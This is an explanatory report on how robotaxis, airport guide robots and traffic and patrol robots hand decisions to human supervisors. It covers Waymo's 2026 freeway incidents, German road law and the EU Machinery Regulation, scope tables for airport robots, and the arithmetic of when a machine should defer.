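# How autonomous robots hand decisions to human supervisors at legal and safety limits

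## What happens when a robot asks a person to decide

Robots that carry passengers, guide travellers or patrol buildings have scoped autonomy, which means they are allowed to act alone only on listed tasks, in listed places and conditions. When a robot reaches one of these limits, it passes the decision to a person. This handover is called an escalation, and the person who receives it is the supervisor. The supervisor may be a few metres away or in another country. Employers have their own titles for supervisors, such as "remote assistance agents" at Waymo and "TeleGuidance tacticians" at Zoox.

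A robot is any machine that senses and moves under its own control, including a driverless taxi. Much of the public evidence about escalation comes from robotaxis, partly because US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven American operators of self-driving vehicles in February 2026 to ask what their supervisors do.

### One request from start to finish

An unusual road closure is a typical reason for a request. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, gives it as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks would benefit from human judgment. *Fleet response*, an explainer from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes a similar case in more detail.

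A Waymo car comes to a construction site where oddly placed cones might close a lane or only shift it. The car's automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it, may then send a question about which lane is closed to an available supervisor certified for that type of request. She sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car detects, and she can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. She indicates the closed lane. In harder cases, she can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider. The car checks her advice against its current sensor data and drives on if the way is safe. If it still cannot proceed, it may have to wait for a roadside crew to retrieve it.

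In its reply to Markey, Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds". Transmission takes up little of that time. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car solves the problem before the supervisor answers. Good advice can also come at a bad moment. In a video cited in the letter, the car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road at the supervisor's suggestion.

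Motional, another robotaxi developer, describes in its letter a car that does more before asking the supervisor to decide. At a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, the car recognises the situation, stops safely, and sends the supervisor a proposed plan and the context. The supervisor approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage.

### From limit to record

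These cases share a sequence: limit, trigger, waiting behaviour, question, answer, action, record.

A vehicle's basic operating limits are the places, speeds, weather and situations for which it has approval, which driving standards call its operational design domain. Narrower limits apply within these. May Mobility's letter mentions a set of pre-approved driving behaviours, which the car may depart from if a supervisor has suggested or approved the choice. Waymo's cars traditionally do not cross private driveways, and the company's explainer shows a supervisor helping a car make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street.

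The trigger is the condition that makes the robot escalate to a person. It differs from the limit itself, because a robot can reach a limit without detecting it. Waymo sets its triggers broadly enough that a car may request context even when it could proceed confidently. People can also start the process. Tesla riders, for example, can call for help from inside the car.

While waiting for a person's answer, a robot can enter a safe stop, the stable state it uses when it cannot continue (driving standards call this a minimal risk condition). Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during a request, while Waymo's keep making driving decisions. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

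The form of the question affects handling time, the time a supervisor needs to understand and answer one request. "Which lane do the cones close?" takes less study than "What should I do?" The supervisor usually answers through remote assistance, giving information or advice from a distance while the robot controls its own movement. In remote driving, the distant person controls the movement directly. An industry consortium made this distinction in a 2023 best-practice document, and most of the seven companies say they use only remote assistance, though Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort at low speed.

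The robot then acts on the person's answer, delays acting on it, or rejects it. Every company told Senator Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office is not convinced and cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car.

The last step is a record of the exchange, although recording starts earlier. Aurora's system starts recording when the supervisor opens the assistance tool, and it links the session to that person's user identity. May Mobility writes each supervisor's proposal to the vehicle's log and records the supervisors' screens. Without a record of both the robot's question and the supervisor's answer, an investigator would struggle to tell whether the supervisor made a mistake or the question was badly framed.

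### Approving, watching and waiting for a call

Supervision arrangements differ in who must act first. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action before the robot takes it. This limits the robot to the supervisor's speed, and a supervisor who approves many sound proposals in a row may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking.

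A person can instead watch the robot and intervene when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does in a test car. This lets the robot work at its own pace, but it relies on human attention, and people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. A watcher in the vehicle still adds protection, and Senator Markey's office argues that a vehicle without one needs far more rigorous remote safeguards.

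Most robotaxi companies use supervisors who respond only when asked. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish; Waymo's supervisors do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They could hardly do so, since in February 2026 the company had about 70 of them on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Motional's supervisors wait for a call and then approve a plan. Zoox says its tacticians monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" for a given car until it sends a request.

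A supervisor who waits for a call depends on the robot to recognise its own limit. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and barred its driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo said that the US 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions. A spokesperson said the company had "temporarily restricted freeway operations" (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*).

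This was the second such stop of the year. Waymo had suspended freeway rides in May after similar incursions, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July. To get the ban lifted, it must now show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A car must detect a problem before it can request help. Waymo's own standard example of a reason to call a supervisor is unusually placed cones, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't call, and under this arrangement nobody else is watching the road.

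### Robots in these roles in 2026

Robotaxis are by far the largest of these deployments. Even after the freeway ban, Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. The cars mostly ask about their own movement, such as which lane or path to take and whether to go.

On 24 March 2026 San José Mineta International Airport (2026) announced a four-month pilot of José, a humanoid guide robot from the local start-up IntBot. José greets travellers near Gate 24 and uses live flight information and floor plans to answer questions in more than 50 languages. Miami Herald's *Why humanoid robots are taking off at airports* explains that José can walk, but IntBot tethered it to a fixed base behind an information desk because a power failure in a crowded terminal could create a safety hazard. The tether removes most of the questions about movement that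 a robotaxi's supervisor faces. The remaining questions concern travellers José cannot help, such as someone who is ill or who asks something the flight data doesn't answer.

In Shanghai, two humanoid robots from the company SkyEnGen began directing traffic near the World Expo Exhibition and Convention Center. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots guide traffic on Shanghai streets* (2026) reports that they were outside the World AI Conference in July. The robots read the traffic lights and direct traffic accordingly. They also patrol, answer visitors in Chinese and English, and remind riders aloud to wear helmets or stop for red lights. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* classes them as auxiliary police officers.

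Hangzhou has a larger and better documented squad. Fifteen wheeled robots in police-style uniform went on duty there on 1 May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that they move between pre-set positions without remote control, while police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) describes a newer model that patrolled and issued warnings at the race on 1 November.

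Indoor patrol robots work for private clients. Cobalt AI's product page *Cobalt Security Robot* describes machines that follow set routes through a building and look for unauthorised access, hazards and other anomalies. Human specialists verify each event and decide whether to escalate it further, and they can speak through the robot at any time.

The operators have published very different amounts about what happens when these robots need a person.

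| Robot | Who supervises | Public account of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| US robotaxis and driverless trucks | Remote company or contract staff | Outlines of the whole sequence; several companies keep exact limits, request rates or internal procedures confidential |
| Hangzhou traffic robots | City traffic police | One trigger and the office that receives the case; nothing on how it answers |
| Shanghai traffic robots | Traffic police, presumably | None in the city's description |
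| José, San José airport | Unstated | None in the airport's announcement |
| Cobalt patrol robots | Remote security specialists | A general statement that people verify events; no triggers or response times |

Hangzhou's traffic robots have an unusually specific rule for handing a case to people. A robot reminds a rider who has stopped over the line or has no helmet. If the rider has not complied after three reminders, the system saves the evidence and sends it to an early warning centre run by the traffic police, according to People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). By late June the robots had issued more than 25,000 warnings in about 648 hours of service, or roughly one every minute and a half. At that rate, the centre would receive cases regularly even if only a small share of riders failed to comply. The number of cases it receives is not public.

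The City of San José owns the airport where José works. The city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) calls for human oversight to ensure that AI systems comply with laws and regulations, but this general principle does not specify who should come to the desk or how soon.

Robotaxi companies have disclosed the most, under pressure from a senator, but their letters leave out the operating rules. Waymo and May Mobility both declined to share request rates or copies of their internal policies, saying competitors could use them. Anyone adapting a robotaxi procedure for an airport or office tower can copy the sequence of steps but will have to set their own thresholds.

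### Risk of harm and authority to decide

Those thresholds are either safety thresholds, which concern the risk of harm, or legal thresholds, which concern the authority to decide. The car at the cones has reached a safety threshold because it cannot determine which lane is open, and choosing the wrong one could hurt someone. A robot can reach a legal threshold even when it has no uncertainty about any relevant fact.

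In Hangzhou, traffic robots hand cases to the police because the robots lack legal authority, which better accuracy would not give them. Popa (2026) reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the robots can direct traffic and spot violations, but enforcement stays with human officers. SUPCON, the robots' maker, puts their accuracy in recognising violations above 95 per cent, a figure that nobody outside the company has confirmed. Even if a robot identified without error that a rider had no helmet and had ignored three reminders, it would have no power to arrest the rider.

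Who can usefully answer depends on whether the robot is asking for a fact or for authorization. Any trained supervisor with a clear view can say which lane the cones close. But a request for authorization has to reach someone who can grant it, and a remote contractor with excellent video may have no more authority to do so than the robot.

Engineering can shift the safety threshold at which a robot asks for help. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles. After improvements in lane changing and avoidance, the figure is about 6 per cent, though these are shares of all requests and do not show how far the total number fell. A legal threshold changes when an authority revises it, sometimes overnight. Since 11 November, a driverless Waymo may not use a California freeway, even when the road is empty and dry, and no supervisor at the company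 can advise it to do so.

Some situations involve both the safety and the legal threshold. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 posed a collision risk, but police were also using them to stop traffic. A car that had found a safe gap between them would still have had no right to drive through it. An indoor patrol robot faces both thresholds when it finds a man in a locked server room at night. It may be sure that he is there but unsure whether he is dangerous. The people who run the building have to determine whether he has permission to be there and who may make him leave.

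## Which decisions the robot may take alone

Building managers can settle much of the server-room case before any intruder arrives. They can write down that the patrol robot films the room and calls the control room on its own, that a guard decides what happens to the intruder, and that the robot never physically restrains anyone. A robot's scope is the set of these rules, written in advance and precise enough for software to follow.

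### Writing the scope down

A scope starts with lists of tasks, places and conditions. A task needs a verb and an end point. "Walk a passenger from the information desk to a gate" is usable, but "assist passengers" would cover almost anything a traveller could ask for. A place is an area on the robot's map with edges the robot can locate. Conditions must hold while the robot works, such as opening hours, a live radio link or a crowd thin enough for it to keep its distance. The robot may act alone only when the task and place are both listed and all the conditions hold. For example, guiding a passenger at noon might be in scope in the main hall but not in the baggage tunnel.

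What a robot can do needs to be recorded separately from where it may do it. Herde (2025), in slides for the testing company TÜV SÜD, distinguishes the operational design domain, the conditions a driving system is built for, from Germany's "defined operating area", the public road space where a particular vehicle may run. The design domain could be urban traffic in central Europe, and the operating area one specific route. Similarly, a guide robot that can handle any smooth floor might have permission to work in only one concourse.

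Each task is divided into decisions, and each decision is marked as the robot's, a supervisor's, or forbidden. The entry for a supervisor's decision should name a supervisor with the authority to make it. The robot does not carry out a forbidden decision even if a supervisor tells it to. Without the forbidden mark, a supervisor facing an angry passenger could approve anything the robot is physically able to do. A last line states that any unlisted decision goes to the supervisor.

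### Four cases at an airport

For a guide robot that can move around a terminal, an airport might write entries like these:

| Situation | Robot may do alone | Who decides, and what | Forbidden to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child who seems to be lost | Stop, stay in sight, talk to the child, call terminal staff | Duty manager: whether to page the parents, where the child should wait | Leading the child away; handing the child to an adult; announcing the child's name |
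| A medical emergency | Call the airport's emergency line, give the location, ask bystanders to make room | Medical dispatcher: what help to send, what bystanders should do | Giving a diagnosis; cancelling the call because the person seems better |
| An unattended bag | Report the place and time, keep its distance, lead its own passenger away | Airport police: whether to close the area | Touching or moving the bag; telling anyone that it is harmless |
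| A passenger who asks to enter a restricted area | Decline, explain, point out the public route or a staffed desk | Access-control office: whether to admit the passenger, with a human escort | Opening or holding the door; using its own access credential for the passenger |

The robot has the most freedom in the medical case. It should call for help without waiting for permission and leave the remaining decisions to the dispatcher, because a needless call makes a paramedic walk across the terminal, while a delay could kill someone. It shouldn't be able to withdraw the call, since a person who stands up after collapsing may still be seriously ill.

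With the child, the risky decision comes later, at the handover. Talking and calling staff do little harm if the robot has misread the scene. Handing the child to the wrong adult could be irreversible, and if the robot announces a name, a stranger could use it to pose as an uncle. The table therefore does not allow the robot to hand over the child. The duty manager can send a member of staff, but she cannot delegate the handover to the robot, however busy the evening is.

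The bag involves both kinds of threshold from the previous section. Nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous, and the robot has no authority to close part of a terminal. The restricted door is a purely legal matter if the robot knows who the passenger is and that the corridor is empty. The ban on the robot using its own credential closes an easily missed loophole, since a passenger could follow the robot through any door that opens automatically for it.

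These entries also need an order of priority. For example, the scope should state that a robot walking someone to a gate abandons that task if another traveller collapses. Several entries would shrink or disappear for a tethered robot like San José airport's José, which can report a bag but can't lead anyone away from it.

### When only an unlawful manoeuvre is left

Germany applied a similar division to driverless road vehicles in 2021, when it added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act. The act requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the starting points. The vehicle's registered keeper must take out additional liability insurance for the technical supervisor (Library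 of Congress, 2021).

The official text of the act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), sets out what happens when a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule:

1. The vehicle puts itself into a safe stop. It halts in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres for continuing the trip and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation.
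3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and decides whether to release the vehicle to carry it out.
4. The keeper stores the number and times of all such releases, along with any commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

Section 1f sets three conditions for releasing a manoeuvre: the vehicle must have signalled it to the supervisor, the data must allow her to judge the situation, and the manoeuvre must not endanger road safety. If all three are met, she must release it. If she cannot judge the situation from the data, she has no duty to release the manoeuvre, and the vehicle stays where it is.

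The standard example is driving around a crashed car through the oncoming lane. It comes from the bill's explanatory note, quoted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a parliamentary paper containing the objections of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, and the federal government's replies. According to the note, the supervisor approves a manoeuvre as permissible in the specific situation even though it would break a rule in the abstract. On that reading, she applies the law to the facts of the situation and has no general power to suspend it.

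The draft obliged the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed one and the data allowed an assessment. The Bundesrat objected that this could give the impression that she had to get the vehicle moving, when staying put is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision. A stationary vehicle can also be an obstacle, though, so staying put needs a decision too. The government accepted the Bundesrat's objection, and the enacted text adds the condition about road safety and an explicit duty to assess the manoeuvre.

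The vehicle must also enter a safe stop when it reaches a limit of its system or the edge of its operating area, when a fault impairs its driving, or when it loses the radio link. If it cannot handle a situation for reasons other than a traffic rule, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre herself. The vehicle carries it out on its own, unless doing so would endanger anyone, in which case it must stop. The supervisor may not enlarge the operating area, which needs approval from the competent state authority or, on certain federal roads, from the company that runs them. The Bundesrat had wanted the federal motor transport authority to approve the areas, but the government refused, arguing that the decision depends on the place and its traffic, which local authorities know better.

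The German government told the Bundesrat in 2021 that the supervisor can intervene only when the vehicle sends a request. But the act is broader, since it requires that the supervisor or a passenger be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. A draft German ordinance, which the European Commission (2024) published in its register of national technical rules, deals separately with remotely steered vehicles and leaves sections 1a to 1k of the act unchanged.

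The act covers motor vehicles on public roads, and police vehicles may deviate from its technical and operating rules where their official tasks strictly require it. The act therefore does not govern a robot inside a terminal or an office, but the procedure would work there too. A guide robot whose corridor is blocked by a cleaning crew could stop, propose a path through a roped-off queue, send a picture and wait for the duty manager to approve the path.

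### The supervisor under the EU machinery rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers many robots that never use a road. It excludes motor vehicles that fall under EU vehicle-approval law and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. It would normally cover an airport guide robot or a private security robot, but probably not a European version of Hangzhou's traffic robots built for the police.

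The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the date given in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risk. Recent changes to EU AI law make the regulation more important for robots. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, explains that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission has yet to set them. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before the regulation applies may stay on sale, so guide robots without the new functions will be around for years.

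The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all essential safety functions in its working area without permanent interaction with an operator. Such a machine must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts and give limited orders remotely. The supervisor may order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. She may do this only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and its protective devices are operational.

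| | German Road Traffic Act | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Driverless motor vehicles in approved public road areas | Autonomous mobile machinery, excluding road vehicles and police machinery |
| Supervisor's powers | Deactivate the vehicle; release or specify a manoeuvre | Stop the machine, start it, or move it to safety |
| What she needs first | Data that let her judge the situation | A view of the machine and its working area |
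| Approving a departure from a rule | Yes, for traffic rules, case by case | No such power |
| If the connection fails | Safe stop | The machine must not be able to operate |

The EU entry in the last row needs careful reading because the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent" but also prohibits operation when the supervisory function is inactive. Together, these provisions seem to require a working channel at all times and a person who can respond to it, though she need not watch the screen continuously. This is similar to the robotaxi arrangement, in which supervisors wait for a call. The alerts must cover unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones, which again depends on the machine detecting them.

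The Machinery Regulation's supervisory function allows only a narrow list of orders. The supervisor cannot suggest a path around a blockage, as a Waymo supervisor can, so a guide robot would have to find its own way around or wait for someone to clear the corridor. A person who guides the robot by remote control becomes a "driver" under the regulation's definitions, and other requirements then apply. The regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines, so it does not cover most of the airport table, such as who may collect a lost child.

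The written instructions for an autonomous machine must define part of its scope by specifying the characteristics of its intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. The machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles around it, and it must do both where the risk assessment calls for it. A guide robot in a busy terminal would depend on detection, since nobody can fence the terminal off from its passengers.

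### From a legal rule to a trigger

All these laws work only if a robot can detect when it has reached a limit. Engineers have to turn a legal limit, which is written for people, into a condition that software can check.

To apply the ban on crossing a solid line, for example, the software needs the position and type of each lane marking, the outline of the vehicle, and the path it plans to follow over the next few seconds. A path breaks the ban if the vehicle's outline would cross a solid marking anywhere along it. The software checks every candidate path before it chooses one.

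Whether the robot should ask for help depends on all the candidate paths together. Let *S* be the candidate paths that make progress without endangering anyone, and let *L* be the paths in *S* that also break no rule on the robot's list.

- If *L* contains at least one path, the robot chooses from *L* and needs no help.
- If *L* is empty but *S* is not, the robot could go on safely but only unlawfully. This is a legal trigger, and it matches the German case of a trip that can continue only through a violation.
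- If *S* is empty, the trigger is one of safety. Permission to break a rule won't produce a safe path.

A condition in the check may be unknown, because sensors cannot always show whether it is true or false. For example, a camera may fail to show whether a worn line is solid or dashed. If the software treats "unknown" as "no violation", the robot will cross the line without asking. Keeping such a path out of *L* is more cautious, but the robot will then send more requests.

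Some rules translate almost perfectly into code. A zone defined by map coordinates and start and end times leaves little to interpret, as does a numbered door in an airport. Other rules depend on concepts that a robot can only approximate. A guide robot might treat anyone under 1.3 metres tall as a lost child if no adult has been within five metres for a minute. That rule would miss a tall ten-year-old who is lost and raise a false alarm about a girl whose father is queuing for coffee six metres away.

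Exceptions cause more trouble because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a vehicle may justifiably use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. That is a good reason for German law to leave the judgment to a person. German traffic rules also exempt police, fire and rescue services in various ways, as the Bundesrat noted, so a vehicle whose predictions assume that everyone else obeys the ordinary rules may badly mispredict what an ambulance will do.

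Police officers' gestures are even harder to handle because they don't appear on any map. In 2021 the Bundesrat asked for an explicit requirement that driverless vehicles obey police signals and make way for vehicles with blue lights and sirens. The government refused, saying that the act already requires driverless vehicles to follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and that these duties are among them. This seems legally sound, but it doesn't help a vehicle decide whether a man in a bright vest with his arm raised is a police officer, a road worker or someone hailing a taxi.

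An instruction can come without a gesture. A planner that treats the patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 as ordinary slow vehicles will try to pass them. The stop signal on a school bus, at issue in an investigation of Waymo in Austin, also changes what other drivers may do, although the road stays the same. An indoor robot faces the same difficulty when a guard waves it back from a spill. A sensible scope would require the robot to stop for any apparent instruction from uniformed staff and ask what it means, even though pranksters will sometimes stop it needlessly.

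Duties can also conflict. A vehicle waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it must both clear the way and stay behind the stop line. If every way of clearing the road breaks a rule, *L* is empty and the German procedure begins with a safe stop, which is the worst response for the ambulance crew. For unavoidable accidents, the act ranks human life above other interests and forbids the system from weighing lives by personal characteristics, but sections 1d to 1l do not similarly rank traffic duties against one another.

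The robot's default of stopping therefore needs its own limits. A scope should specify where the robot must not wait, such as in front of a fire door or an ambulance bay, and what it should do if it gets stuck there. For an airport robot, rolling slowly to the nearest wall will often be enough, but a car has fewer such options.

### Why delay should not buy a violation

A designer can program a robot to weigh a numerical penalty for breaking a rule against a penalty for delay. This method suits many uncertain judgments, but it doesn't suit legal limits. The penalty for delay grows as the robot waits, and the robot will break the law once that penalty exceeds the one for the violation.

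Suppose that a robot loses 60 points for breaking a rule and two points for each minute it waits. After half an hour it will break the rule, whatever the rule protects. If the company operating the robots halves the number of supervisors, answers take longer and more robots reach the thirty-minute mark. At roadworks, the extra violations would put construction workers at risk, though they gain nothing from a faster taxi ride.

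It is better for the robot to apply the rules first, discarding every path outside *L*, and then use delay, comfort and energy to choose among those that remain. If none remain, it asks the supervisor. The German act is consistent with this order because it does not include delay among its three conditions for a release. A supervisor therefore has no more reason to approve a manoeuvre after an hour than after a minute.

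A robot is never completely sure of the facts, so even under a strict rule it needs a threshold for how confident it must be before it treats a lane as closed. Raising the threshold reduces needless requests to supervisors but makes the robot miss more closures. The threshold can depend on how much harm a missed closure would do, but it shouldn't become more permissive because the passenger is late for a flight.

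A more practical objection is that human drivers often bend minor rules to keep traffic moving, and a car that never did so would block narrow streets. This is fair for some rules, and the German release procedure allows such exceptions, but a named person must approve each one and a record is kept. If the same exception comes up every day at the same corner, somebody should ask the authority to change the rule there. That pattern would be hidden if the software decided by itself, using a numerical penalty for breaking the rule.

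### Authorities that redraw the limits

Authorities change the limits while robots are working, and in California they can now do so within minutes. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules adopted on 28 April 2026, some effective at once and others phased in over the following months. Local emergency officials may send manufacturers an electronic directive that closes an area to driverless vehicles. A manufacturer that receives one has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and stay out until the incident ends.

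Software handles this kind of rule well because the rule arrives as a boundary and doesn't require the car to interpret gestures. Cars already inside the area are harder to handle. The company has two minutes to send its instruction, but the department's announcement gives no deadline for the last car to leave. A fire engine might block a car's only exit. If the car has also lost its connection, it won't receive the directive, and a safe stop would leave it in the area that officials wanted to clear. A scope should cover this case explicitly, perhaps by letting police or firefighters move the car. The new rules require that first responders have access to a manual override.

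The rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds over a two-way link. Unlike an escalation, which the robot starts, these calls come from a person at the scene who needs something from the robot's operator. A quick answer is only useful if the person answering can do something about the car. An airport could adopt the same standard by putting a phone number on each guide robot and testing at night whether anyone answers.

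When a driverless car commits a moving violation in California, police can now issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which avoids having to find a driver to blame. The department presents this as a way to improve visibility and accountability, and its announcement mentions no fine. The notices should also help check the scope, since several at one junction would suggest that a rule is missing from the software or that its condition does not work there. Germany left a related question open in 2021. The Bundesrat warned that criminal offences tied to driving would not apply to a technical supervisor who ignored a vehicle's warning and endangered someone without injuring them, and it asked for a review.

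Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A stopped robot can cause harm too, so an emergency plan that covers only collision avoidance would miss the problem that led to the rules.

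California's new rules also let the department impose targeted restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. These restrictions closely match the places and conditions in a written scope. An operator who writes the scope in the same terms can apply a restriction by changing one entry instead of searching the code for everything that depends on it.

Narrowing a scope is generally much faster than widening it. Before deploying light vehicles commercially in California, a manufacturer must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then prepare a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. In Germany, an operator must comply with the withdrawal of a permit or an operating area even while challenging it. An airport could copy this asymmetry by letting any shift manager close an area to the robot, but only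 one named office open a new one. That office would also have to consider the Machinery Regulation, under which an unplanned software change that creates or increases a danger can count as a "substantial modification" if the machine then needs additional protection.

### The November freeway restriction

The restriction on Waymo that took effect on 11 November 2026 is the most drastic recent example. It covers testing and ordinary operation on California's freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the motor vehicle department, said the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar events on 18 May. The department had therefore tried a narrower response before it closed the freeways to the company's driverless cars.

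Groveman's statement describes what the cars did, but not whether any of them requested help from a supervisor. If none did, extra supervisors would have made no difference. If the cars requested help and drove on before anyone answered, the fault lies in what they do while waiting. If a supervisor approved the route, the problem lies in the exchange between the supervisor and the car.

German law requires keepers to store data whenever a technical supervisor intervenes and to give the data to the authorities if they request it and need it for their work. A regulator could use these records to find out when supervisors intervened. California's new reporting rules cover collisions, miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, but the department's summary of the rules does not mention requests for help.

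The restriction also replaced a condition the cars had trouble checking with one they can check easily. A car needs only a map to stay off freeways, but to stay out of a construction zone it must recognise cones, signs and workers that may have arrived an hour earlier. However, the restriction rules out a large amount of lawful and probably safe driving on freeways with no roadworks.

Guide and patrol robots can use the same approach with much less disruption. If a guide robot cannot reliably tell whether a staff door is closed to the public or propped open for a delivery, its owners can exclude the whole corridor from its scope until it can. Passengers who need that corridor will have to walk with a member of staff.

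## How a robot or decision tool judges that it should defer

A written scope leaves many decisions to the robot, and the robot will get some of them wrong. For example, a guide robot allowed to choose its own path through an airport's main hall might mistake a glass panel for open space. A robot therefore needs a way to judge when asking a supervisor is worth the trouble. Decision-support tools, such as software that reads chest X-rays, need the same judgment. Researchers call it deferral when such a tool leaves a case to a person instead of answering itself.

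### What a question costs

Let *p* be the machine's chance of error on a case, *h* the person's chance of error on the same case, *W* the cost of a wrong action, and *A* the cost of asking, which includes the supervisor's time and the delay. A machine that acts alone has an expected cost of *pW*. A machine that asks pays *A* every time, and the person may still be wrong, so its expected cost is *A* + *hW*. Asking is better when

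*pW* > *A* + *hW*, which is the same as *p* − *h* > *A*/*W*.

Suppose that a wrong action costs 1,000 points, a question costs 5, and the person errs in 1 per cent of cases. *A*/*W* is then 0.005, and the machine should ask whenever *p* is above 0.015. Changing one number at a time moves that threshold:

| Situation | *W* | *A* | *h* | Ask when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
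| Requests have to queue | 1,000 | 30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| An error does a hundred times the harm | 100,000 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.01005 |
| The supervisor has a poor video feed | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.055 |

Because of the queue, a robot with a 3 per cent chance of error would ask a supervisor on a quiet morning but act alone at rush hour, although bystanders face the same danger at both times. This may be tolerable when the robot is choosing between two corridors, but legal limits do not allow this trade-off.

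Higher stakes lower the threshold towards *h* but never below it. If the person is no better than the machine, *p* − *h* is zero or negative, and asking only adds to the expected loss, however much harm an error would do. The operator then has to improve the person's chances of being right, with better video or a specialist, or give the robot a safer option than either answer, such as stopping. The robot must still ask when it needs authorization, because only the supervisor can grant it, even if the robot is more accurate.

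Older research on machines that may decline to answer did not model the person who would decide instead. It gave every refusal the same fixed penalty *c*, so a machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. In the starting example, *c* would be 0.015 (the penalty for asking plus the expected penalty for the person's errors, divided by *W*), and the machine would answer when it was at least 98.5 per cent confident.

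### Calibration and selective prediction

The rule requires an estimate of *p*, the chance that the machine is wrong. Most recognition software attaches a number to each answer that looks like a probability. The software is calibrated if answers with a stated 2 per cent chance of error turn out wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the software is overconfident, the stated chance might be 1 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent. In the starting example, the machine would then act alone, with an expected loss of 50 points, when it would lose only 15 by asking.

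Calibration is hard to check at thresholds this low. In 100 decisions with a reported error chance of 1 per cent, a calibrated machine will make about one mistake and one that errs twice as often as it reports will make about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even in 1,000 decisions, the two machines will make about 10 and 20 mistakes, and chance can shift such counts by three or four.

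In selective prediction, the machine handles the cases in which it is most confident and leaves the rest to a person. If its mistakes are mostly among the cases it is least confident about, handling fewer cases should lower the error rate on those it handles. An operator can then measure the error rate at each confidence cut-off and choose one, even if the confidence figures themselves are wrong.

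Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested how well such rankings work for deciding when a robot should act. They used three sets of recordings from which software had to recognise what a person was doing. The software was right about 96.5 per cent of the time on a set of eight everyday activities recorded with wearable sensors, 63.5 per cent on seven activities filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and 46 per cent on a set with 20 activities. They compared seven ways of scoring uncertainty. The simplest used only the model's ordinary output, while those that needed more computation ran the model 30 times or combined three models.

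The choice of score mattered far less than the threshold. On the first-person videos, the other six scores agreed with the simplest one on at least 97.8 per cent of decisions to act or defer. When the software acted only on the most confident tenth of cases, its error rate fell from 36.5 to 19.9 per cent. A robot with these figures would still be useless, because it would hand over nine cases in ten and get about one in five of the others wrong.

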